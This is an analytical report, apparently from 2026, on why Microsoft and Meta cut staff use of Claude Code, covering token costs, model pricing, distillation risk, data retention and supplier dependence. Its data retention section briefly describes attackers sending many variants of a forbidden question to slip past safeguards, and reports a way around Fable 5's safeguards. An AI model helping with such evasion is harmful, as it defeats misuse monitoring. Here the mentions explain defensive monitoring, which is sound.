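One person told the newspaper in August that the public version would run on Meta's own latest model. Asianet Newsable's October article reports that Meta made this change for the launch. The agent is now called Muse, but it is a separate product from Meta's models of the same name and from Muse Code. UA.News' *Zuckerberg said Meta was prepared to spend up to $200 billion* reports that the agent handles errands such as shopping, buying cinema tickets and scheduling meetings.

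The switch matters for Meta's bill from Anthropic, but has no direct bearing on the 30,000 lost users, who were employees working with a coding tool. While Muse was in development, Meta paid Anthropic only for requests from the people building and testing it. By changing models before the launch, Meta avoided paying for customers' requests as well. That expense would have grown with Muse's popularity, and could have been large because an agent that works all day can use a great many tokens. The switch may also have ended part of the spending that The New York Times' sources described in August. If so, Meta's payments to Anthropic would have fallen that autumn even if no engineer had changed tools.

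## How much of the change does cost explain?

Cost explains why Microsoft and Meta began to limit their employees' AI use in 2026, and it explains much of the timing. Companies with no AI model of their own to promote set similar limits in the same months. Cost is a weaker explanation for which AI tools the two companies moved their staff to, because a company that only wanted smaller bills could have switched them to cheaper Claude models.

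### How a coding agent runs up a bill

A coding agent is expensive mainly because the tool resends the whole exchange in every round. In the earlier example of a 30-round session, the model receives 1.17 million tokens, of which only 68,000 (about 6%) are new.

Providers reduce this cost with caching. They store the result of processing a stretch of text and reuse it when the next request begins with the same text. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that customers pay much less for cached input than for fresh input, and the most for output, which the model has to generate one token at a time.

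The discount lowers the bill but doesn't stop it from growing. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on making coding agents cheaper, points out that caching does not reduce the number of tokens a model processes. If the session above runs to 60 rounds instead of 30, the new text roughly doubles but the repeated text grows 3.6 times. In a long enough session, the repeated text makes up most of the bill, even at the discounted price.

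*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports how a developer at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, used Claude Code over 28 days in May and June. The tool made 31,901 requests with an average of 480,000 input tokens each, and 99.3% of the input came from the cache. At list prices, the bill was $8,785, including $7,601 for cached input and $504 for output. Without caching, the same work would have cost $77,059.

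The Pegatron developer, whose agents ran day and night, was an extreme case, but a high share of cached text is normal for Claude Code. Cached text made up 96% of input in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of coding agents repairing software bugs.

The cost of a task is also hard to predict. Bai, Huang and colleagues gave eight models the same 500 programming problems, four times each. On average, a model's most expensive attempt at a problem cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another. Success rates levelled off at moderate cost, and in the most expensive attempts the agents kept opening and editing the same files. The models' predictions of their own token use were consistently too low.

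### What one task costs

Muse Wonder, which Meta launched in October, costs $4 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.20 for cached input and $20 for output, according to Journal du Net's *Muse Code*, a French review of Meta's coding agent. A task that takes 5 million tokens of input, 90% of them cached, and 100,000 tokens of output would cost $2.00 for fresh input, $0.90 for cached input and $2.00 for output, or $4.90 in total. For an engineer who sets ten such tasks a day, 20 working days would cost $980.

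The same work on Claude Opus 5.5 also costs $980, because the three prices in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* match Muse Wonder's. Claude Fable 5.2 costs nearly twice as much, but in *Claude Fable 5.2* Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding. The table also lists two cheaper Claude models, with prices from Anthropic's *Pricing*, and Muse Spark 1.3, with prices from Meta's *Muse Spark*. Opus 4.8, which came out on 28 May, is included to show what Claude cost around the time the cuts began, using prices from an Anthropic rate card.

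| Model | Fresh input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | One task | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $8.90 | $1,780 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $7.25 | $1,450 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $4.90 | $980 |
| Muse Wonder | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $4.90 | $980 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $2.90 | $580 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 | $1.73 | $345 |
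| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $0.10 | $5 | $1.45 | $290 |

The Claude figures are slightly too low because they leave out a surcharge for caching. Anthropic charges 25% more than the fresh-input price for text it caches for five minutes, and Claude Code cached almost all of the Pegatron developer's fresh input. With the surcharge, the task costs $5.40 on Opus 5.5. However, Anthropic negotiates discounts with its largest customers, so Meta and Microsoft may have paid less than these prices.

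The size of the example is realistic. Journal du Net planted five bugs in a small program and asked Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, to find them. It fixed all five in 19 minutes, using 4.96 million input tokens and 163,000 output tokens, which cost about $6. Muse Code also fixed all five in the same time, with slightly more input but only 65,000 output tokens. Those tokens would have cost about $3.24 at Muse Wonder's prices, though the reviewers used a stronger version that Meta doesn't sell by the token. Two models with the same token prices can therefore cost quite different amounts for the same job.

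At Opus 5.5's prices, the median of $300 in Microsoft's unofficial spreadsheet would pay for about three tasks like the one in the example per working day. Meta's reported average of $3,500 per Claude Code user would pay for about 36 a day. Few people could supervise that many one at a time, so Meta's heavier users were probably running several agents at once or leaving them running for hours.

Anthropic's prices fell a good deal during the year. At Opus 5.5's prices, the Pegatron developer's 28 days would have cost about $3,990, less than half the original bill, mostly because cached input is 60% cheaper. Anthropic estimates that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. If Opus 5.5 was already available when Microsoft's executives last revised their projection, some of the drop of more than a third, the main figure in the October coverage, could reflect lower prices rather than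 less use of Claude.

### Making a model or buying one

When Meta's own engineers use Muse, Meta pays for the chips, the electricity and the people who run them rather than the list price, and it keeps the margin that would otherwise go to Anthropic. List prices are a poor guide to that cost. Meta offers a version of Muse Spark 1.3 to customers who let it use their data to improve its products. The example task costs about eight cents on that version instead of $1.73. The computing is presumably much the same, so the difference reflects what the data is worth to Meta.

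At the latest reported rate, Meta was spending about $1.4 billion a year on Claude Code. If running Muse cost half as much as buying Claude, replacing all of that use would save about $700 million a year. Meta was going to train Muse anyway, for its consumer agent and for outside developers, so an engineer who switches adds only the cost of running the model. A company that trained a leading model only for its own programmers would also have to pay for the chips, the researchers and the failed experiments out of that saving.

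A processor running an engineer's coding agent can't serve a paying customer at the same time or be leased to another company, as Meta has discussed doing with its computing power. How much revenue this use displaces depends on how busy the chips are, as the Pegatron study shows.

After the month with Claude Code, the developer used GLM, a Chinese model that anyone can download, for 28 days on the company's own hardware. Peng and colleagues valued the four processors it needed at $16 an hour. On a shared system, where the project would pay only for 160 working hours, the month would cost $2,560, or 71% less than Claude. Paying for the processors around the clock would raise the cost to $10,752, or 22% more than Claude. At the later Opus 5.5 prices, the shared system would be only 36% cheaper than Claude.

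In the cheaper month, when the developer used GLM, three-quarters of the changes they saved were fixes, compared with 46% while they used Claude. When Peng and colleagues added labour and running costs at Taiwanese rates, the shared system was still 40% cheaper than Claude, but the dedicated one was 44% more expensive. The study followed one person on one project, who changed the tool and the model at the same time, so it can't show how Muse would compare. It does show that owning the hardware saves money mainly when many people keep it busy, as tens of thousands of engineers at Meta could.

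Meta had a stronger incentive to switch in the summer than the current price lists suggest. In July, Zuckerberg said Muse Spark 1.1 cost about 25% of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models (Quartz, 2026, citing Bloomberg). That is consistent with the table, where the task costs 24% as much on Muse Spark 1.3 as on Opus 4.8, though the match doesn't show that the models are comparable. Muse Wonder, which was priced the same as Opus 5.5, didn't come out until October. By early that month, half of the Meta employees who used Claude Code had already stopped.

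Unlike Meta, Microsoft moved staff to a model that another company trains, but it isn't an ordinary customer of that company, OpenAI. Under the agreement the two announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's commercial arm and could use OpenAI's models until 2032. None of the coverage of the cuts gives the price, if any, that Microsoft pays when its employees use those models. If Microsoft pays only for the computing, its position is close to Meta's, except that it doesn't bear the training costs. Its employees' use would still take up chips that could serve Azure customers.

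Public prices alone would have given Microsoft little reason to switch. In July, GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, cost as much as Opus 4.8 for fresh input and 20% more for output, according to Peng and colleagues. OpenAI's models may still have been cheaper per task if they used fewer tokens. In Bai and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems. But both models date from 2025, and one of the study's authors is affiliated with Microsoft AI. The result makes Parikh's claim of "greater value" from OpenAI's models plausible but can't confirm it for GPT-5.6 Sol.

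When a company uses Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for building with AI models, Anthropic calculates the charge at its own rates, less any negotiated discount. If the same arrangement applies to Microsoft's employees, Microsoft still pays Anthropic's prices when it runs Claude on Azure, its own cloud service.

### Companies with no model to promote

Companies without a competing model would have had no reason to limit Claude if cost were only a pretext. The consulting firm Accenture is the clearest test, because it doesn't develop frontier models and has a commercial interest in Claude's success. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and give Claude Code to tens of thousands of the firm's developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it Anthropic's largest deployment ever.

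Ten months later, Accenture limited most of its employees to $29 of Claude use a month. The limit took effect on 1 October, according to a memo that 404 Media obtained and Singharia described in *Accenture sets ₹2,700 per employee monthly limit on Claude AI usage*. At Opus 5.5's prices, $29 pays for about six of the example tasks. Some employees had been using $1,000 or more a month.

Accenture employees who need more than $29 of Claude use can get it by supplying a code for the project or team that will pay. TechRadar's *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude* (2026) therefore describes the $29 as a soft limit. Some staff also have a Premium plan with $250 of use a week, enough for ten example tasks every working day. Accenture was evidently still willing to pay for serious programming if someone with a budget had approved it.

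The low general allowance makes sense given an earlier leak. *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* reported on audio, obtained by 404 Media, in which Accenture discussed how to stop non-technical workers from using up companies' token budgets on trivial jobs such as turning PDFs into slides. A $29 limit would do that with little effect on a programmer whose project has money.

Uber went through the same cycle. It ranked teams by their AI use, and in April its chief technology officer said it had spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026). Uber then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month for each coding tool. The cap applied to Claude Code and its rival Cursor, so Uber was not singling out Anthropic. The software developer Willison calculated that an engineer who used two tools up to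 the limit would cost $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for an Uber engineer in the US. He considered the cap a rational response to overspending.

Other companies also tried to slow their spending. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* draws on leaked chats, emails and dashboards from half a dozen companies, including Adobe, Amazon and Atlassian. At least one company's AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month, and managers were pleading with staff to choose less powerful models. Amazon has its own AI models, so it is a less useful comparison than Accenture or Uber.

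Many companies also questioned what they were getting for their money. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% said AI had reduced their costs by less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. A company with that result might want to limit its AI spending no matter who supplied the model.

### Bills that few companies could forecast

Only 11% of nearly 400 businesses in a recent survey could accurately forecast their AI spending, The Free Press Journal reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. This isn't surprising, given how much the cost of a single task can vary. That variation should partly even out across thousands of employees, but a shared change in habits doesn't. When a company's engineers all start leaving agents running overnight, the company can no longer use last quarter's bill to predict the next one.

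AI spending is also very unequal across businesses. The same article gives July figures from the AI index of Ramp, a business payments company. The median US business spent $11.95 per employee on AI, while the median among the top 1% was $7,400, about 600 times as much.

Microsoft's original projection works out to about $374 per employee per month for Claude alone, about 30 times Ramp's figure for the median business. Meta's latest reported bill for Claude Code works out to about $1,600 a month for each of its roughly 70,000 employees, including those who never use it. Both companies were well below Ramp's top 1%, many of which are probably small software firms. But a startup with 20 employees that spends $7,400 on each has a monthly bill of $148,000. Meta's was more than $100 million, so even a modest saving per person would pay for a team to manage the spending.

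Microsoft also faced the problem as a seller. Until the end of May, a GitHub Copilot subscription included a fixed number of requests, and a quick question counted the same as an agent session lasting several hours. On 1 June, GitHub kept subscription prices the same but replaced the requests with a dollar credit that runs down as the customer uses tokens. GitHub had been absorbing much of the cost of long sessions and called the old system unsustainable, according to *A era do consumo de tokens sem limite acabou* ("The era of unlimited token use is over"), an interview with Jay Parikh in the Brazilian magazine Veja.

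Parikh told Veja that the old prices had suited a product that mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. Now a single request could run for 30 minutes. Some developers complained that they had used up a month's credit in a few hours. Parikh also confirmed that Microsoft has internal caps on its own employees, who can ask for exceptions for special projects. His statement is better evidence than the unnamed sources behind the reported $10,000 limit, although he gave no amounts.

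The new billing took effect in the same month that Microsoft's Experiences and Devices division was moving its engineers from Claude Code to Copilot. The timing supports the cost explanation because the people who ran Copilot knew how expensive agents had become.

### Where cost stops explaining the choice

Cost explains the spending controls well. Microsoft's caps and division budgets, Meta's dashboard and alerts, and Accenture's $29 all make someone responsible for a bill that had been growing unchecked. The timing also loosely fits, because Microsoft's licence cancellations and Meta's planned budgets both fall at the turn of a financial year.

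Cost makes it harder to explain the choice of replacement. Accenture and Uber limited how much their employees could spend and let them decide how to use the money. Meta and Microsoft could also have directed employees to a cheaper Anthropic model. At current prices, the example task costs 41% less on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Opus 5.5, and 70% less on Haiku 4.5, which is cheaper than even Muse Spark. Weaker models may need more attempts, which would reduce the savings, but engineers could have kept Claude Code and their habits of working with it. The memos and emails that became public instead recommended Copilot, OpenAI's models and MetaCode.

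For Meta, cost may explain part of that choice, because running a model it has already trained could be cheaper than paying any outside supplier. Cost is a weaker explanation for MetaCode, which had five times as many users as Muse Code in October and may still offer other companies' models. Meta saves little or nothing when an engineer selects Claude in MetaCode.

At Microsoft, cost explains the second step better than the first. The second step, making GPT-5.6 Sol the default, could have reduced costs directly if Microsoft's terms with OpenAI are as favourable as its stake suggests. The first, moving engineers from Claude Code to Copilot CLI in June while Copilot still mostly selected Claude, would have saved some licence fees but left most of the token costs in place. In an interview with Bhatia of The Indian Express at GitHub's annual conference, Parikh gave quality and business continuity,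 as well as cost, as reasons for not relying on a single supplier.

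## What reasons besides cost did the companies have?

Both companies were building products that compete with Claude Code, and this explains their choice of replacements better than cost does. When engineers use their employer's own tool, they help improve it and send less money to a rival. The companies also worried about training data and confidentiality, but each concern led to only one narrow restriction, in June 2026. Nobody has produced evidence that the US government's actions against Anthropic influenced either company's cuts.

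The evidence for these reasons varies a great deal. The table shows who gave each one and which decision, if any, it accompanied.

| Reason | Company | Who gave it | Decision it accompanied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Claude's output out of training data | Meta | Internal documents | Limits in one division, June |
| Shaping its own coding tool | Microsoft | An executive's internal memo | End of most Claude Code licences in one division |
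| Ending payments to Anthropic | Microsoft | Its AI chief, on the record | None in particular |
| Lowering Anthropic's revenue before its listing | Meta | Two unnamed people, describing an executive's remark | None in particular |
| Protecting confidential data | Microsoft | Unnamed sources | Limit on Claude Fable 5, June |
| Not relying on a single supplier | Microsoft | An executive, on the record | None in particular |
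| The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Neither | A journalist's comment | None |

### How Claude's output could end up in a Meta model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. A company can do this deliberately by sending the stronger model many thousands of questions and training its own model on the answers.

It can also happen by accident. Suppose an engineer in Meta's Applied AI Engineering division is writing a practice problem for MetaCode about merging overlapping calendar bookings and, to save time, asks Claude Code for a sample solution and tests. If Meta trains on the solution, its model learns to imitate Claude's code. If Meta uses only the tests, Claude has less influence, but its tests still help determine which of the model's attempts count as correct.

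Ordinary product work could have the same effect more slowly. If an engineer elsewhere in the company fixes a bug with Claude Code, the fix can become part of Meta's shared code. When Meta trains a model on that code a year later, the company may have no record of which lines Claude wrote. It also can't simply delete those lines from a finished model, so it might have to retrain the model without them.

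In June The Information reported on internal guidelines that strictly limited how the division's engineers could use Claude Code and Codex. In one memo, Meta told teams to pause some tasks that used these tools, warning that the tools' output could get into Meta's training data and cause "serious escalations with partner companies". According to The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex*, engineers could not use AI output to create test tasks or analyse code, and a person still had to review the work. Meta responded that it had clear rules for the responsible use of AI tools, but did not confirm or deny the pause.

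The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026) inferred that Meta did not want to be the next company accused of distilling another company's models. Anthropic had just accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack, and in April Elon Musk had admitted that his company xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

But distillation became a problem for the division because Meta had already decided to build a replacement for Claude Code, so the problem doesn't explain that decision.

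The argument could also apply to all of Meta's engineers, though no source attributes this broader version to Meta. If Meta plans to train future models on all its engineers' code, every line that Claude writes could be a problem, and moving everyone to Muse Code would reduce that risk. But Meta still had about 30,000 people using Claude Code in October, and a company that took the risk very seriously would probably have banned it for most of its staff.

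### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement is narrower, prohibiting customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, apart from a "Permitted Exception". Both companies let customers own the output. Under Anthropic's terms, Meta would own the code that Claude wrote for it but could not train a competing model on that code.

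Anthropic's rule, read literally, covers tools as well as models. An engineer who used Claude Code to write MetaCode's menus would be building a competing product, even if Meta never trained a model on the code. The restrictions The Decoder described concern training and testing, so Meta may have read the rule more narrowly or had a different contract. Large customers often negotiate their own terms, and Meta's contract with Anthropic is not public.

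Microsoft's case also suggests that other agreements can apply alongside the standard terms. Copilot CLI runs Claude models even though it competes directly with Claude Code, so Anthropic must have agreed to that in some form.

Under the standard terms, Anthropic can suspend a customer that breaks the rule, and it accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. It can also end the contract if the customer fails to correct a serious breach within 30 days. OpenAI can suspend access too. Its agreement normally protects both sides from claims for lost profits, but a customer that breaks the restrictions loses that protection.

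The "escalations" in the memo could mean a suspension of Meta's access to Claude, a lawsuit or an angry phone call between executives. A suspension would have hurt Meta badly in June, when it relied on Claude for both its employees' coding and its consumer agent.

Microsoft also trains competing models, so it has the same reason to be careful. Suleyman (2026) wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that the company trains its reasoning models from scratch and does not distil from other labs. This requires Microsoft to keep Claude's output out of its training data. No one has reported that it limited its engineers' use of Claude for this purpose, or that the issue played any part in the licence cancellations.

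### What a company learns when its engineers use its tool

When Microsoft ended the licences in May, Rajesh Jha argued in a memo that the company could shape Copilot CLI to its own needs. That reason fits this step, which cost explains less well than the others. Copilot still mostly used Claude, but Microsoft's engineers were testing their own company's tool instead of Anthropic's.

Part of the benefit is product testing. *Microsoft starts canceling Claude Code licenses* (2026), from the minor news site ClawdBytes, reports that Microsoft was asking for bug reports and feedback on Copilot CLI before the June deadline. An engineer might report that the tool forgets an instruction halfway through a long task. While both tools were available, the same engineer could have switched to Claude Code without reporting the problem.

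The other part is training data. Each session leaves a record of the request, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the test results. The record can also show whether the engineer kept the code, rewrote it or threw it away. A company can use such records to build practice tasks for a model and reward successful attempts, a method called reinforcement learning.

Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's in-house model development, described the "trace of real work an agent completes" as a company's most valuable data in this process. He reported that Microsoft had tuned one of its own models for Excel until it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at up to ten times the efficiency. He was promoting a tuning service that Microsoft sells, so the figure may be a best case. Still, his account explains why Microsoft would want its engineers' sessions to improve its own coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, which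 it designed for GitHub Copilot and compared to Claude Haiku.

Anthropic's terms make this reason stronger, because they bar customers from training a competing model on Claude's output, which is an important part of the record of a Claude session. If an engineer does the same work with Muse, Meta can train on the whole record. No one at Meta has publicly given training data as a reason for the switch, but Meta's discount on Muse Spark 1.3 for customers who share their data suggests that it values such records.

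The argument is weaker for Microsoft's choice of GPT-5.6 Sol as the default in August, because OpenAI trains that model. Microsoft still learns how its tool performs, but it is unclear whether it may train its own models on GPT-5.6 Sol's output, though its licence to OpenAI's technology might allow this. For MetaCode, the benefit to training depends on which model the engineer selects.

### A supplier that is also a rival

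Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has made the most direct public statement about Anthropic of any executive at either company. In June he told Bloomberg that Microsoft paid Anthropic a lot of money and wanted to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost". The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays* also quotes him calling Anthropic "extremely expensive".

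Suleyman was talking about all of Microsoft's payments to Anthropic, including those for Claude in its commercial products. He also had an interest in promoting his own team's models. Microsoft had just announced seven of them at Build, its annual developer conference, and a high price for Claude made them look more attractive. His statement shows what a senior executive wanted, but it was not an instruction to employees.

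His stated reason was cost, though he also saw Anthropic as a competitor. According to the Miami Herald, which cites Benzinga, he told the Financial Times that his team was "less concerned" about the consumer products of Google, Meta and OpenAI and was concentrating on business customers and coding, which are Anthropic's specialities.

Microsoft's contracts make cost and rivalry hard to separate. The Next Web noted that Microsoft gets OpenAI's models at a discount until 2032 but has no comparable deal with Anthropic. Replacing Claude would therefore save Microsoft more per token than replacing an OpenAI model at the same list price, and would also take business from the company that worried Suleyman most. Building its own substitute for Claude had only recently become an option for Microsoft, because its contract with OpenAI barred it from developing frontier models independently until late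 2025.

In July, Bloomberg reported, citing one person familiar with Microsoft's AI strategy, that the company's own MAI models were handling requests in Excel and Outlook that had previously gone to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models* reports that they were handling tens of thousands of these requests a week. It adds that MAI models were also available in GitHub Copilot, and that Microsoft planned to add a MAI transcription model to Teams.

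The change was small. Copilot handles many millions of prompts a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI’s and Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), and 90,000 requests would be less than 2% of even five million. OpenAI lost some of this work too, so Microsoft was not acting against Anthropic alone.

Microsoft was also considering a Chinese supplier, DeepSeek, and was testing one of its models for Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, as part of a wider plan to use more companies' models. Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026) reported that customers would be able to choose whether to use the model and that Microsoft would run it in its own cloud. Charles Lamanna, an executive responsible for Copilot, said that some users ran hundreds of tasks a week and that the costs could go "very high", which is a reason to look for cheap models from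 any company, including another competitor.

When Microsoft reduced its employees' use of Claude in 2026, most of them moved to an OpenAI model as their default, not to Suleyman's models. The cuts were consistent with his goal, but they mainly benefited OpenAI.

Although Microsoft had good reason to buy less from Anthropic, it also had a financial interest in the company's success. It had agreed to invest in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend $31 billion on Microsoft's cloud, even if Anthropic didn't use the capacity, according to prospectus figures quoted in thezvi, a newsletter about AI. Anthropic's cloud agreements run for seven to ten years. Spread evenly over that time, the commitment is worth $3.1 billion to $4.4 billion a year to Microsoft, at least three times what Microsoft had projected it would spend on its employees' use of Claude.

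### Claude inside Office

Anthropic also competes with Microsoft inside Microsoft's own software. In May it introduced Claude features for Excel, PowerPoint and Word. Business Today, citing The Information, reported that these features have fewer than a tenth as many weekly users as Microsoft's paid Copilot in Office. The comparison came from an employee familiar with Microsoft's internal data, and Microsoft has not published it.

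The low figure reassured Lamanna and Jacob Andreou, who share responsibility for Copilot, that Microsoft could keep its customers. If so, fear of losing Office customers probably wasn't a major reason to cut employees' use of Claude. Investors were more nervous, and Microsoft's shares fell more than 3.5% after Anthropic announced tools for making spreadsheets and dashboards directly in Claude. The shares later recovered part of the loss.

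The comparison may understate the threat, because Anthropic's features were new while Copilot had been part of Office for years. It also leaves out programming, where many of Microsoft's engineers had preferred Claude Code. That preference was awkward for a company that sells coding tools, and it may be another reason Microsoft wanted its staff to use Copilot.

### Friedman's remark about the listing

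Rivalry with Anthropic may have been one of Meta's reasons. Nat Friedman, Meta's head of AI product, told some employees that using only Meta's own coding tools or OpenAI's could lower Anthropic's revenue before Anthropic listed its shares, according to The Next Web, which cited two people who spoke to The New York Times.

Friedman could have been describing a likely side effect or encouraging staff to bring it about. His mention of OpenAI makes encouragement more plausible. Moving engineers to OpenAI's tools would not have improved Meta's products, and nobody has reported that it would have saved Meta money, but it would have taken revenue from Anthropic just as effectively as a move to Muse Code. But he may have mentioned OpenAI only because Meta's engineers already used Codex.

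Even if Friedman wanted to hurt Anthropic, Meta may not have cut its use of Claude for that reason. The June memo on costs gave budgets and tracking as the purpose of the new system, and no source says that Zuckerberg or anyone else set a target for Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic announced in early June, about a week before the memo, that it had filed confidentially for a listing. But Meta's bill was already growing quickly by then, so the timing doesn't show why Meta made the cuts.

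Other evidence of hostility is indirect. In an August essay that did not name Anthropic, Zuckerberg accused leading AI labs of trying to consolidate power while describing a future "filled with doom". Tomasz Tunguz, an investor at Theory Ventures, told The New York Times that "everybody's gunning" to destabilise the listing, but he gave no evidence about Meta's decisions in particular.

Meta and Anthropic were also willing to do business with each other. In June, Anthropic offered to buy up to $10 billion of computing power from Meta over two years. Meta was already paying Microsoft hundreds of millions of dollars a year to rent AI models, so it was not opposed in principle to buying from competitors. Rivalry gave Meta a reason to welcome a fall in its use of Claude. But the case that it set out to damage Anthropic depends on one remark, relayed by two people, and the listing went ahead in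 November.

### Confidential data and Claude Fable 5

Microsoft objected to a data retention condition that Anthropic introduced for business customers when it released Fable 5 on 9 June. Until then, many of these customers had used Claude under an arrangement called zero data retention, in which Anthropic did not keep their prompts or the model's answers. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic would keep both for 30 days.

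Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's staff could not read the stored text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could in certain cases, such as when an automated system flagged possible harm. The company logged each access. Babu reported for Reuters that Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years.

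The day after the launch, The Verge reported that Microsoft had left Fable 5 off the list of models employees could choose in their version of GitHub Copilot. According to Warren, in *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns*, Microsoft's lawyers were examining the new rules, mainly because of concerns about customer data and confidential information. For example, an engineer investigating a customer's technical problem might paste part of the customer's files into a prompt, and a copy would remain outside Microsoft's control for a month. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* adds that Microsoft told staff to use its own alternatives in the meantime.

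Microsoft still offered Fable 5 to its Copilot and Foundry customers, who could decide whether to accept the rule. Its employees kept access to every other Claude model because zero data retention still applied to those. The concern therefore explains the limit on Fable 5 but not the wider cuts.

The restriction also had little time to affect spending on its own. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone on 12 June, three days after its release. In September it launched Fable 5.1 and let eligible customers use it without data retention (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). If Microsoft was eligible, this removed its main objection before The Information published its October article. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft's lawyers ever approved the model for staff.

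Data retention was a wider commercial problem for Anthropic. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company had predicted its data retention policy would "pose real risks to our business success". In November it began to let customers keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans the data there for signs of attacks, but the company can't read it. More than 100 customers, including unnamed "big tech companies", helped develop the system.

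No source connects Meta's cuts to data retention. Asianet Newsable's October summary mentions privacy as a concern of Anthropic's business customers in general, not as Meta's or Microsoft's reason for moving staff away from Claude.

### The June shutdown and reliance on one supplier

On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that, to comply, the company had to disable both models for all customers. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

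Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department used export controls to issue the order. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method mainly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same.

The incident gave employers a reason to avoid relying on one model. A company with engineers from many countries could lose access to that model without notice, and might have to check its staff's nationalities before using it again. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such controls.

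However, the shutdown came too late to explain the first cuts. By mid-May, Microsoft had decided to end the Claude Code licences, and Meta sent its memo on AI costs three days before the order. The shutdown could have influenced later steps, such as Microsoft's change of default model in the summer. In an interview, Jay Parikh mentioned business continuity when he explained why Microsoft did not want to depend on a single supplier, but the published account does not connect his comment to the shutdown.

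In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, Jan Karstens, the chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, said that teams prepared to lose any model "barely noticed" the shutdown, while everyone else had to scramble. The article also cites a survey of 500 US executives by Zapier, an automation company, in which 47% said their business would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service. These answers show how common the worry about depending on one supplier was, but neither Karstens nor the survey provides evidence about Microsoft or Meta.

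The replacements would offer only partial protection. A similar order against an OpenAI model would disrupt Microsoft in the same way, and one against Muse could lock out Meta's own foreign engineers. A tool like Copilot CLI helps more, because its users could switch to another company's model without learning a new program. The risk of such orders is therefore a good reason to prefer Copilot CLI to Claude Code, but a weak reason to move the default from Claude to GPT-5.6 Sol.

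The Next Web, citing Engadget, reported in June that Google had limited how much Meta could use Gemini models for coding and chatbots because Google lacked computing capacity. Relying on its own models would protect Meta from such limits, but The Next Web didn't say whether the limits influenced Meta's plans for Claude.

### The Pentagon's designation

The US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web reported in October that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation on 25 September. The Information published its article on Meta and Microsoft ten days after the ruling, which may be one reason the two stories became linked.

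TechRadar suggested in October that the designation would have changed how businesses saw Anthropic, but it cited no one at Meta or Microsoft who gave this as a reason for the cuts. The designation could matter to Microsoft because it sells to the US military. However, a company trying to distance itself from Anthropic would probably have stopped selling Claude first, and Microsoft did not.

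## Can the in-house tools replace Claude Code?

A Claude model solves about as many benchmark tasks in other coding tools as it does in Claude Code. Microsoft engineers who moved to GitHub Copilot CLI but kept using Claude therefore probably lost little code quality, though many had preferred Claude Code. Changing the model is riskier, because in an independent test in September, the best Claude models beat both Microsoft's new default, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model Meta first put in Muse Code. Meta's October models appear to have closed much of the gap with Claude. MetaCode, the replacement with the most users at Meta, has no public test results.

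### The same model in different tools

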